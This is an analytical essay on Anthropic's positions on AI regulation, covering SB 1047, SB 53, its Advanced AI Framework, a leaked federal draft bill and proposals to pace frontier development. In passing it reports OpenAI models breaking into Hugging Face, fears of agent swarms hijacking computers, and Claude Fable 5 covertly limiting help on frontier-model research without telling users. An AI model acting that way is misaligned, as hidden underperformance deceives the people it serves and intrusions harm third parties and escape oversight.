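SB 1047's cost threshold would have stayed suitable for longer than SB 53's fixed compute threshold. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the same rate, the cost of a training run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP will fall from about $139 million to less than $100 million in just over a year. SB 1047 would then have stopped covering that run, but SB 53 will still apply to it.

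Large AI companies mostly opposed the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, according to ThePrint, and Meta argued that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead.

### The changes Anthropic asked for

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) declined to support SB 1047 as it stood but promised its support if legislators made all the changes it listed. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

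Anthropic proposed to rely on liability instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but could decide what it contained. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop its product from being useful to a terrorist, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so the developer should have a duty to try.

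This resembles the product liability that Sacks recommended two years later, and it is just as poor a remedy for a very large disaster. Anthropic also wrote that sceptics could ignore "risks they don't believe in" at their own peril, but the public would bear much of the risk.

Some of the other requests would have helped small companies. Anthropic asked that a business fine-tuning another developer's model take on the full duties only if it spent at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $300 million, the threshold would have been $30 million.

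Anthropic also asked legislators to delete SB 1047's section on uniform pricing for compute and AI models, which would have limited how far large sellers could favour some customers over others. It wanted the section removed because it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. That may be a fair criticism of a safety bill, but the section dealt directly with the market power of companies that own chips and models, so the request fits poorly with Amodei's later claim that Anthropic's proposals favour challengers.

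### The August letter and the veto

Legislators adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) judged there that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Amodei liked that the bill required developers to publish safety protocols and be honest about them, and that it linked the quality of those protocols to developers' liability. He still worried that the state could issue binding requirements for auditors and that the Attorney General could go to court before any harm had occurred.

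Newsom agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He then appointed a working group of experts to advise on a new approach.

Amodei described his part in the episode in a post on X in December 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries a Chinese translation. He had concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and he did not count Anthropic, which then had 500 employees, as large. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill, drafting alternative versions and writing most of the July letter. He thought Anthropic came close to softening the industry's opposition, but the other companies still found the amended bill too strict.

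By that account, Anthropic's concessions did not achieve their immediate purpose. They may still have been worth trying, since a stricter bill would probably have met at least as much opposition. Amodei also blamed AI safety advocates. His impression was that they helped build the coalition against regulation in 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause. The companies in that coalition had commercial reasons to resist regulation, whatever the advocates did.

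### Whether Anthropic objected to the low threshold

In August 2026 Amodei told Baker that SB 1047 had a lower exemption threshold than SB 53, "but we objected to that." Neither of Anthropic's 2024 letters contains that objection. The proposal in the July letter uses the same $100 million threshold, and the letter describes a safety policy like Anthropic's as "a reasonable burden" for companies that can afford to train such a model. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that the bill would affect large developers "while largely exempting smaller players."

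Anthropic accepted the threshold in writing. It came closest to objecting in the July letter, where it asked legislators to let a state agency raise the threshold later. Amodei may have gone further in private, since he discussed several versions of the bill with Wiener's team.

An objection would have been reasonable, because the two bills treat a startup with rich investors differently. Suppose a company has $80 million in revenue and spends $167 million of its investors' money on a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on this company, while SB 53 exempts it from the heaviest ones.

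Amodei also told Baker that both measures completely exempt companies below their thresholds. But SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies, including those that trained no models, to check the identity of customers who bought large amounts of compute.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, previously a narrower bill, to carry out the working group's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the approach as "trust, but verify". The July version had no revenue threshold until the Assembly committee added one of $100 million to spare startups, along with annual outside audits to begin in 2030.

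Further amendments on 5 September weakened the bill. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says legislators narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and kept companies' assessments of their internal models from the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments.

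SB 53 as passed is much closer to what Anthropic had wanted in 2024 than SB 1047 ever was.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| The state does not decide what a safety plan contains | Partly met: non-binding guidance on plans, but binding requirements for auditors | Met |
| No new state division for frontier models | Partly met: another agency took over some of its powers | Met |
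| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Not met | Met, except where lives are in imminent danger |
| Narrower whistleblower rules that exclude contractors | Not met | Met |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Not met | Met |
| The quality of a safety plan affects liability after a catastrophe | Met | Not met |

Anthropic had called the missing item "the core of the proposal". In August 2024 Amodei also warned Newsom that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53's fines for breaking a framework go slightly further than public disapproval, but they do little about a weak framework.

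The similarities don't show that Anthropic caused the September cuts. Amodei wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which Wiener used as one of his sources, and that Wiener then had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was neutral. The committee's explanation is consistent with this. But Anthropic itself had sought some of the cuts, such as the removal of contractors, a year before, so they were not simply concessions it made to get other companies' consent.

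### The endorsement and the opposition

In its statement of 8 September, Anthropic (2025) praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It said that it preferred a federal law to a "patchwork of state regulations", but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one.

Anthropic also argued that competition could push developers to disclose less. If one company publishes a worrying test result and its rival keeps a similar result secret, customers may choose the rival, and the first company may stop publishing even if it would like to be open. A law that requires all large developers to disclose removes this advantage of secrecy, so a company could support it out of both self-interest and concern for safety.

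Anthropic also supported the exemption for smaller companies, writing that they were less likely to build powerful models and should not have to bear unnecessary burdens. But it wanted the law to go further. It warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models and asked for more detail about developers' tests, though it requested nothing on liability. It also asked for regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

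Anthropic's statement also didn't mention CalCompute, the part of SB 53 most relevant to Amodei's worry about who owns the chips. The law sets up a 14-member group to plan a public computing cluster that would widen access to compute, but only if the legislature provides the money.

Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED (2025). OpenAI opposed it, as Constantin later reported. Meta had objected to SB 1047, but Amodei did not say which large company Wiener had to persuade to support SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety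 bill, SB 53* also lists the Consumer Technology Association among those lobbying against the bill.

### Startups as customers and as competitors

After Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture that October, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 applied only to "the very largest AI companies". He said Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He added that damaging startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

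The argument works for startups that build products on Claude, because they pay Anthropic and most of them will never train a model large enough for SB 53 to matter. The argument is much weaker for startups that train their own models, because they compete with Anthropic. A company could want many startups to build on its models but few to train their own.

The exemption itself is better evidence, because Anthropic supported it even though it could help rivals and Anthropic did not qualify for it. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million spared companies between those figures the law's heaviest duties, and those companies are the most likely to become serious competitors. Anthropic was far above both figures, with annualised revenue of about $7 billion in October 2025 by Amodei's account.

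### What the law cost Anthropic

The endorsement is weak evidence of self-restraint, because Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires. It published a safety policy and long reports on its models, and it acknowledged that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December Anthropic became the first major company to explain how it would comply. The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control of a model.

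Anthropic did give up the freedom to abandon these practices quietly. It can still weaken its framework, but only in public, which is a real but mild constraint on a company under commercial pressure.

Large competitors that published little had to do more than Anthropic to comply with the law. In 2024 Amodei had complained to Newsom that some companies had no safety protocol and others were vague about theirs. Making these companies catch up would raise their costs while barely affecting Anthropic's. The environmental controls that Hewlett-Packard supported were similar in this respect. But the costs of complying with SB 53 are too small to have given Anthropic much of a competitive advantage.

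Anthropic probably suffered more politically. It broke with most of the industry and drew attacks from the White House, and Amodei later attributed some officials' hostility partly to the company's work on state laws. He also said an investor had made extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright. But supporting safety laws may help a company that markets itself as careful win customers and staff.

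### Stronger laws in other states

Laws that require more than Anthropic already does are a better test of its motives. Amodei wrote in December 2026 that SB 53 was only a start, and that its passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also claimed a key role in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

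Anthropic gave up more by supporting the Illinois law than by supporting SB 53, because the Illinois law requires independent audits. The cost of the audits matters less than the fact that outsiders can find problems Anthropic would prefer not to publish. The audits also apply to competitors above the revenue threshold but not to smaller ones, as they should under Amodei's argument to Baker.

Anthropic was wary of SB 1047's audits in 2024, but in June 2026 it began calling for mandatory testing. The change looks less opportunistic given what Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024, that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. Anthropic's call for testing came slightly less than two years after that letter.

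OpenAI also changed its position, but after an accident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. About a month later, on 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to the law, though Anthropic had listed improvements before the bill passed. The monitoring OpenAI wanted closely matches its own incident, so it would address a proven danger but might miss a future one that takes a different form.

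### A company that helps write its own rules

Both companies were asking for rules that they would have to follow. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) mentions social media users who suspected that Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors.

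Amodei conceded in December that Anthropic is not free of bias, but asked critics not to dismiss its views automatically. He argued that training and releasing models gives the company unusual insight into how a rule would work in practice. That is probably true, but officials who lack that experience cannot easily tell good advice from self-serving advice.

His example was a law that lets the government block the release of a model. Amodei thought that making officials justify each decision, for instance to a court, could be stricter in practice than giving them blanket power, even though blanket power sounds tougher, because officials who never have to explain themselves can approve models carelessly. This fits his general case for fair institutions, but he named no agency where officials had done this. If the developer could release the model before the court ruled, a slow case would favour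 the developer.

Amodei also insisted that Anthropic had lobbied for the same things in private as in public. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, by his account, most of the work was private. One exception is the leaked draft of a federal bill, and he admitted that its language on overriding state laws was too broad. If legislators published the amendments that companies send them, voters could see what each company had asked for.

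## Federal proposals aimed at the leading models

Complying with SB 53 costs too little to slow a frontier company, so the law provides no evidence about whether regulation would help a challenger catch up. The federal measures Amodei described to Baker might provide that evidence, because they could affect how soon a company releases its best model or uses it for research.

### Rules that move with the frontier

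A fixed threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ FLOP, applies the same number to every company. A rule tied to the frontier compares each model with the best one at the time. On the Artificial Analysis index, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in early December and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. A rule for all models above 330 would cover both, while a rule for models within 10 points of the leader would cover Fable 5.2 but not K3.1 Pro. If the leader later reached 400, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could release a model as good as Fable 5.2 and still be exempt from the second rule.

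The moving threshold gives challengers more room, and it makes more sense when the aim is to slow the leader. But tests for dangerous capabilities need a fixed threshold, at least for the minimum that every capable model must pass, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no safer when a competitor releases a stronger one.

Amodei's first federal example combines the two. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, and Amodei wanted it to test frontier models more strictly than weaker ones. New dangers will probably appear first in the strongest model. By the time a challenger's model reaches the same level, the testers know what to look for and which safeguards worked, so its test can be shorter. They would still need to test it, because the challenger might have weaker safeguards or publish the model's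 weights.

Demis Hassabis's proposal for a body like FINRA is harder to classify. Brokerage firms fund FINRA through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An AI version could give smaller members lighter duties, but only if those members or a supervising agency had enough influence over its rules. If members' influence grew with their revenue, the frontier companies would write the rules for their smaller competitors.

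Pacing, or slowing AI development, is the clearest example of a rule aimed at the leading models. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Anthropic prefers a version that would slow only the leading companies, as Amodei had told Baker.

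In September Amodei (2026) set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm this, without halting training. He gave two reasons for wanting it now. First, AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, after the break-in at Hugging Face, he feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

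The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to do this on its own. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

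Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Baker a month earlier, because the leaders must lose some of their advantage if challengers are free to catch up. The two statements are compatible if he meant frontier companies' advantages over one another. Those would survive if all the companies slowed down equally, so such an agreement would not change which of them is ahead.

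### What a 75-day wait does to a six-month lead

Amodei (2026) proposed a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. A company that finishes a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. The rule by itself would not stop the company from selling the model during the wait.

Suppose the wait is 75 days, the leader is six months (182 days) ahead of its closest follower, and both need T days to build each new model. To find the rule's largest possible effect, suppose also that the leader makes no progress on its next model during the wait.

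The leader finishes a model on day 0, waits until day 75 to start the next one, and finishes it T days later, on day 75 + T. The follower finishes its equivalent of the first model on day 182. If the follower does not have to wait, it starts its next model immediately and finishes on day 182 + T, so the lead falls from 182 days to 107. A second wait cuts the lead to 32 days, and the follower moves ahead during the third.

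The result changes if the follower learns from the leader's releases, for example through distillation or by copying published methods. A delay to the leader's next model then delays the follower's lessons as well. The lead after each wait is

new lead = old lead − 75 × (1 − s)

where s is the share of the leader's delay that also reaches the follower. If s is 0.5, each wait reduces the lead by 37.5 days. If the follower can only imitate, s is 1 and the lead stays at 182 days however often the leader waits.

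The rule could also come to cover the follower. If it applies to any company less than 90 days behind the leader, the follower is exempt through the first two waits. It is then 32 days behind and has to wait too, so the lead stops shrinking. Under a fixed capability threshold, each company has to wait when it reaches a given level. The follower then finishes its first model on day 182, starts the next on day 257 and is again 182 days behind.

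| Position of the follower | Lead after one wait | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not slowed at all | 107 days | 32 days | Follower is ahead |
| Half of the leader's delay reaches it | About 145 days | 107 days | About 70 days |
| Progresses only by imitating the leader | 182 days | 182 days | 182 days |
| Must wait once it is less than 90 days behind | 107 days | 32 days | 32 days |
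| Must wait at the same capability level as the leader | 182 days | 182 days | 182 days |

Amodei's claim that pacing helps challengers is therefore true only for some versions of the rule and some kinds of challenger. Companies that do their own research gain the most, while those that depend on distillation gain little.

A follower could do even better if the rule applied only to the model's own developer. While the leader was selling its new model but could not use it for research, the follower might buy access and do research with it. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover customers who develop frontier models.

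Real leads would shrink more slowly, because a company could continue its research with older models during the wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates the delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If the 60–90 day wait began in January 2027, Lifland (2026) expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. On the first estimate, a leader six months ahead of an unslowed follower would still be about four months ahead when it fully automated its research.

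Lifland calls even that calculation generous because it applies the wait to every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into several small ones.

Six months is also longer than American companies' lead over the best Chinese open-weight models on some measures. A single wait that delayed only American companies could remove most of K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's requests include the Chip Security bill and two others.

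### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Before it took up pacing, Anthropic had proposed a broader system of mandatory tests. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this system to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He wrote that transparency laws had been right while nobody knew what form the risks would take. The strong hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had convinced him that governments now needed the power to block dangerous models.

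Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework* the same month. A developer has to meet both of the following conditions to be covered:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The FLOP threshold is a tenth of California's, but the second condition exempts many companies that exceed it. The startup in the SB 53 examples, with $80 million in revenue and a model above California's threshold, would have no duties under the Framework if it spent less than $1 billion a year on research and development. The company with $2 billion in revenue and a smaller model, which SB 53 exempts, would be covered if it earned that money from AI. Whether a company is covered therefore depends more on its wealth under Anthropic's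 proposal than under California's law.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, some researchers went further and proposed that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on the company, for example on its annual spending on research or compute, and less on the features of a particular model.

The spending condition limits how much the Framework helps challengers. A startup can spend $1 billion a year long before it has much revenue, and reaching the frontier takes far more than that. Nearly every challenger that could realistically catch the leaders would therefore come under the Framework before it did. Complying would still cost little relative to such a company's budget, unless the government delayed or blocked its model.

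Anthropic wants covered developers to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Developers would publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. Every six months, they would publish a report on the overall risk from their models, including risks from internal use. They would also have to report critical incidents to the government within 15 days, protect their models from theft, and regularly test those defences.

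Each developer would have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer. Anthropic recognised that companies might seek out lenient evaluators, so it suggested that the government license or rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones to developers at random.

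The Framework leaves open how the government should stop a dangerous model. An agency might be able to issue fines, forbid new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could act if a developer failed to complete the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time and access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic also listed ways to limit the agency's power, such as requiring it to sue for any remedy or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

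Under one of those limits, the agency would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and could not favour or penalise a developer for unrelated reasons. This would protect a challenger from an official who preferred an incumbent. It would also stop the agency from being more lenient with a challenger whose model was as capable as the leader's, so this part of the Framework is consistent with a fixed line.

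The agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and Anthropic expected that a capability threshold might eventually have to supplement the FLOP threshold. Congress should override state laws only on the specific subjects a federal system covered, and only if that system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the Framework.

### The draft bill and Sacks's objection

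Anthropic's lobbyists turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. In *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, Bot Mutiny (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework."

The draft is a useful test of what Amodei told Baker because a bill has to define exactly who must comply. It classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks objected the next day that this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. He added that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Amodei says he wants something close to that, so on this point the two men disagree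 more about the wording than the principle.

Under the same assumptions as for SB 53, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million now and would cost about $3.4 million in five years. Sacks is therefore right that the compute threshold alone would eventually cover companies far from the frontier.

But the compute threshold alone doesn't determine which companies would have duties. SB 53, for example, has a separate revenue threshold. If Anthropic's draft keeps the Framework's test for revenue or research spending, most startups will remain exempt no matter how cheap computing becomes. The spokesperson's statement suggests that the draft keeps this test, but Sacks's prediction makes sense only if it doesn't. 24/7 Wall St. mentions only the compute threshold. Amodei's claim that the rules would spare challengers is true of the Framework, but wouldn't be true of a bill that dropped the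 revenue or spending test.

### The objection that the draft was too weak

AI safety advocates attacked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Hashim accepts that Anthropic's draft is better in some respects, including on company security and the risks of automated AI research. He objects mainly to how it handles evaluators, the process for blocking a model and state laws.

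The draft differs from Anthropic's own Framework on all three.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Free of financial interests in the developer, with licensing or published standards as options | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
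| Who decides | An agency or a court, depending on the option lawmakers choose | A federal court, after a petition from the Commerce Department |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal system is very strong | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Later changes | An agency reviews the criteria for coverage every year | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

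Under the draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Anthropic had described this problem in June and suggested remedies, so their omission from the draft seems unlikely to be an oversight. Cheap, undemanding audits would save challengers some money but do little to restrain the leaders.

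Blocking a model would be difficult under the draft bill. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to make the case in court itself, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, but according to Hashim, the court would owe no deference to them or to the department. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

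That instruction would probably favour the largest companies. Blocking a model that hundreds of millions of people use would disrupt far more lives than blocking a startup's model, so a court weighing harm to users would have more reason to leave the popular model alone. A large company could also pay more lawyers to fight the case. These effects conflict with what Amodei told Baker about Anthropic's proposals.

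Calvin thought the draft might make court orders against a model harder to get than they are under existing law. Besides overriding laws such as SB 53, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law replacing many state safety laws should at least be able to adapt over time. Under the draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

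Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because a bill could impose paperwork on many small companies and still lack the power to stop a large one. That would be the worst combination for Amodei's argument, since it would burden challengers without restraining the leaders.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said policymakers had asked what the Framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. For example, it left out pacing because the idea was so new that the company was still working out whether and how to put it into law.

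Amodei promised to revise the language on state laws. He wrote that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress would not pass an AI law unless it limited state or federal regulation in some way. That account of the politics is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's first offer went further than its own Framework allowed.

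Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. He agreed that the standard of proof "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wrote that the new power would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This seems to conflict with Stanciuc's description of the draft, in which no other official may suspend a model. The difference matters to Anthropic because the administration used export controls to force its models off the market in June.

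Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible. Even so, workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wanted the government to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Anthropic had suggested a similar option in June, with temporary restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period.

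A clear legal procedure would benefit both governments and developers. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum, a think tank, cites the June episode as an example of the uncertainty both face without one. The dispute is over how much the procedure should require of the government.

Cimino defended the figures of $1 billion and 50 people by saying that they came from California law, though he was open to changing them. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on, and it does not require the state to prove that a disaster is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove this before a court could block a model.

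Amodei gave the break-in at Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing AI down, although he wrote in September that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could have asked a court to block OpenAI's models only by showing that they were about to do much more harm.

In December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, according to EconoTimes. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally take part in the company's lobbying in the coming months.

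Given the admission, the draft is good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbying can produce but not of what Amodei himself wants. Legislators work from the text they receive, and anyone who judged the company's proposals by Amodei's essays could have been misled about what it was asking Congress to pass.

### The five measures of November 2026

The essay in which Amodei proposed the waiting period, published about six weeks after the leak, describes five principles for federal legislation.

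1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies would have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the safety measures worked as described.
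4. **A speed limit.** The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Governments would slow the development of the most advanced models so that safety work could keep up.

These principles answer several objections to the October draft. Licensed testers would replace evaluators who certify themselves. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied could still be sued for harm it had caused through carelessness.

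The embedded evaluators would also help enforce the speed limit. Nobody outside a company can easily see whether its researchers are using a new model to build the next one, but an evaluator with an employee's access could. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic can accommodate a few outsiders more easily than a lab with 50 employees, so the definition of a frontier company matters more for this measure than for a published report.

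Anthropic also agreed to try a 14-day version of the waiting period by itself. In the simple example, each wait would reduce its lead over every competitor by at most 14 days. Lifland estimates that continuing the 14-day waits until AI could do most research and office work would delay the research milestone by about two weeks and the office-work milestone by about four. He considers the longer waiting period a good first step but far too short. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China.

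Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how to control the pace of frontier AI development. Lifland favours a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Those thresholds would be fixed, so a challenger that reached them would have to meet the same standard as the leader. But it might do so faster than the leader did if the leader had already published the safety methods it needed.

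In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the proposals as rules for all frontier AI companies and reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. The proposals would clearly cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and would exempt smaller challengers. If Congress used the Framework's definition, they would also cover any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and passed either the revenue or the spending threshold.

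For larger challengers, the effect of the speed limit depends on what a new model must be "significantly" better than. If it is compared with the company's own previous model, every covered company has to wait in turn, and a leader that is six months ahead keeps that lead. If it is compared with competitors' best model, only the leader waits, and its lead could fall to 107 days after a single model.

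## Whether safety rules reduce a company's power

Amodei argues that governments should regulate frontier AI companies because AI concentrates power. His argument holds only for the kinds of power that safety rules limit. A company that loses 75 days of its lead to a waiting period still has its revenue and lobbyists, and still decides what customers may do with its models.

A company has market power if it can charge well above its costs or keep competitors out, and political influence if it can shape what governments do. In his June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and job losses. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) reported that he had also announced $200 million for research into AI's effects on society.

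A developer also directly controls what its model will do and for whom. Anthropic used that control when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the model's documentation that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but kept them. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Anthropic did not need a large market share to impose these limits, and they affected the people who might build a competing model.

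### What each rule limits

Disclosure rules such as SB 53 mainly weaken a company's political influence. A company that has to publish its risk assessments and report its accidents will find it harder to persuade officials that nothing is wrong. It can still set its own prices and write its own safety framework. Disclosure also means more when a law requires it. The New Republic reports that before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, a few European oil producers published fairly plausible plans to scale back production, apparently because they feared governments might force them to. Governments never forced them, and the industry has since retreated from most of its climate plans.

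With outside testing, a company is no longer the only judge of its own models, but it may have to control its users more closely to pass. After the government objected to Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the disputed technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse. A law that makes developers responsible for misuse would give them a reason to watch and restrict their users.

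If the government can block a release, the company no longer has the final say over whether the public gets a model. Amodei told ABC News that the government should have this power "in a narrow way". His June essay limits the power to the four risks in Anthropic's Framework, so an agency could not block a model on the grounds that its developer overcharged for it or refused to sell it to a competitor.

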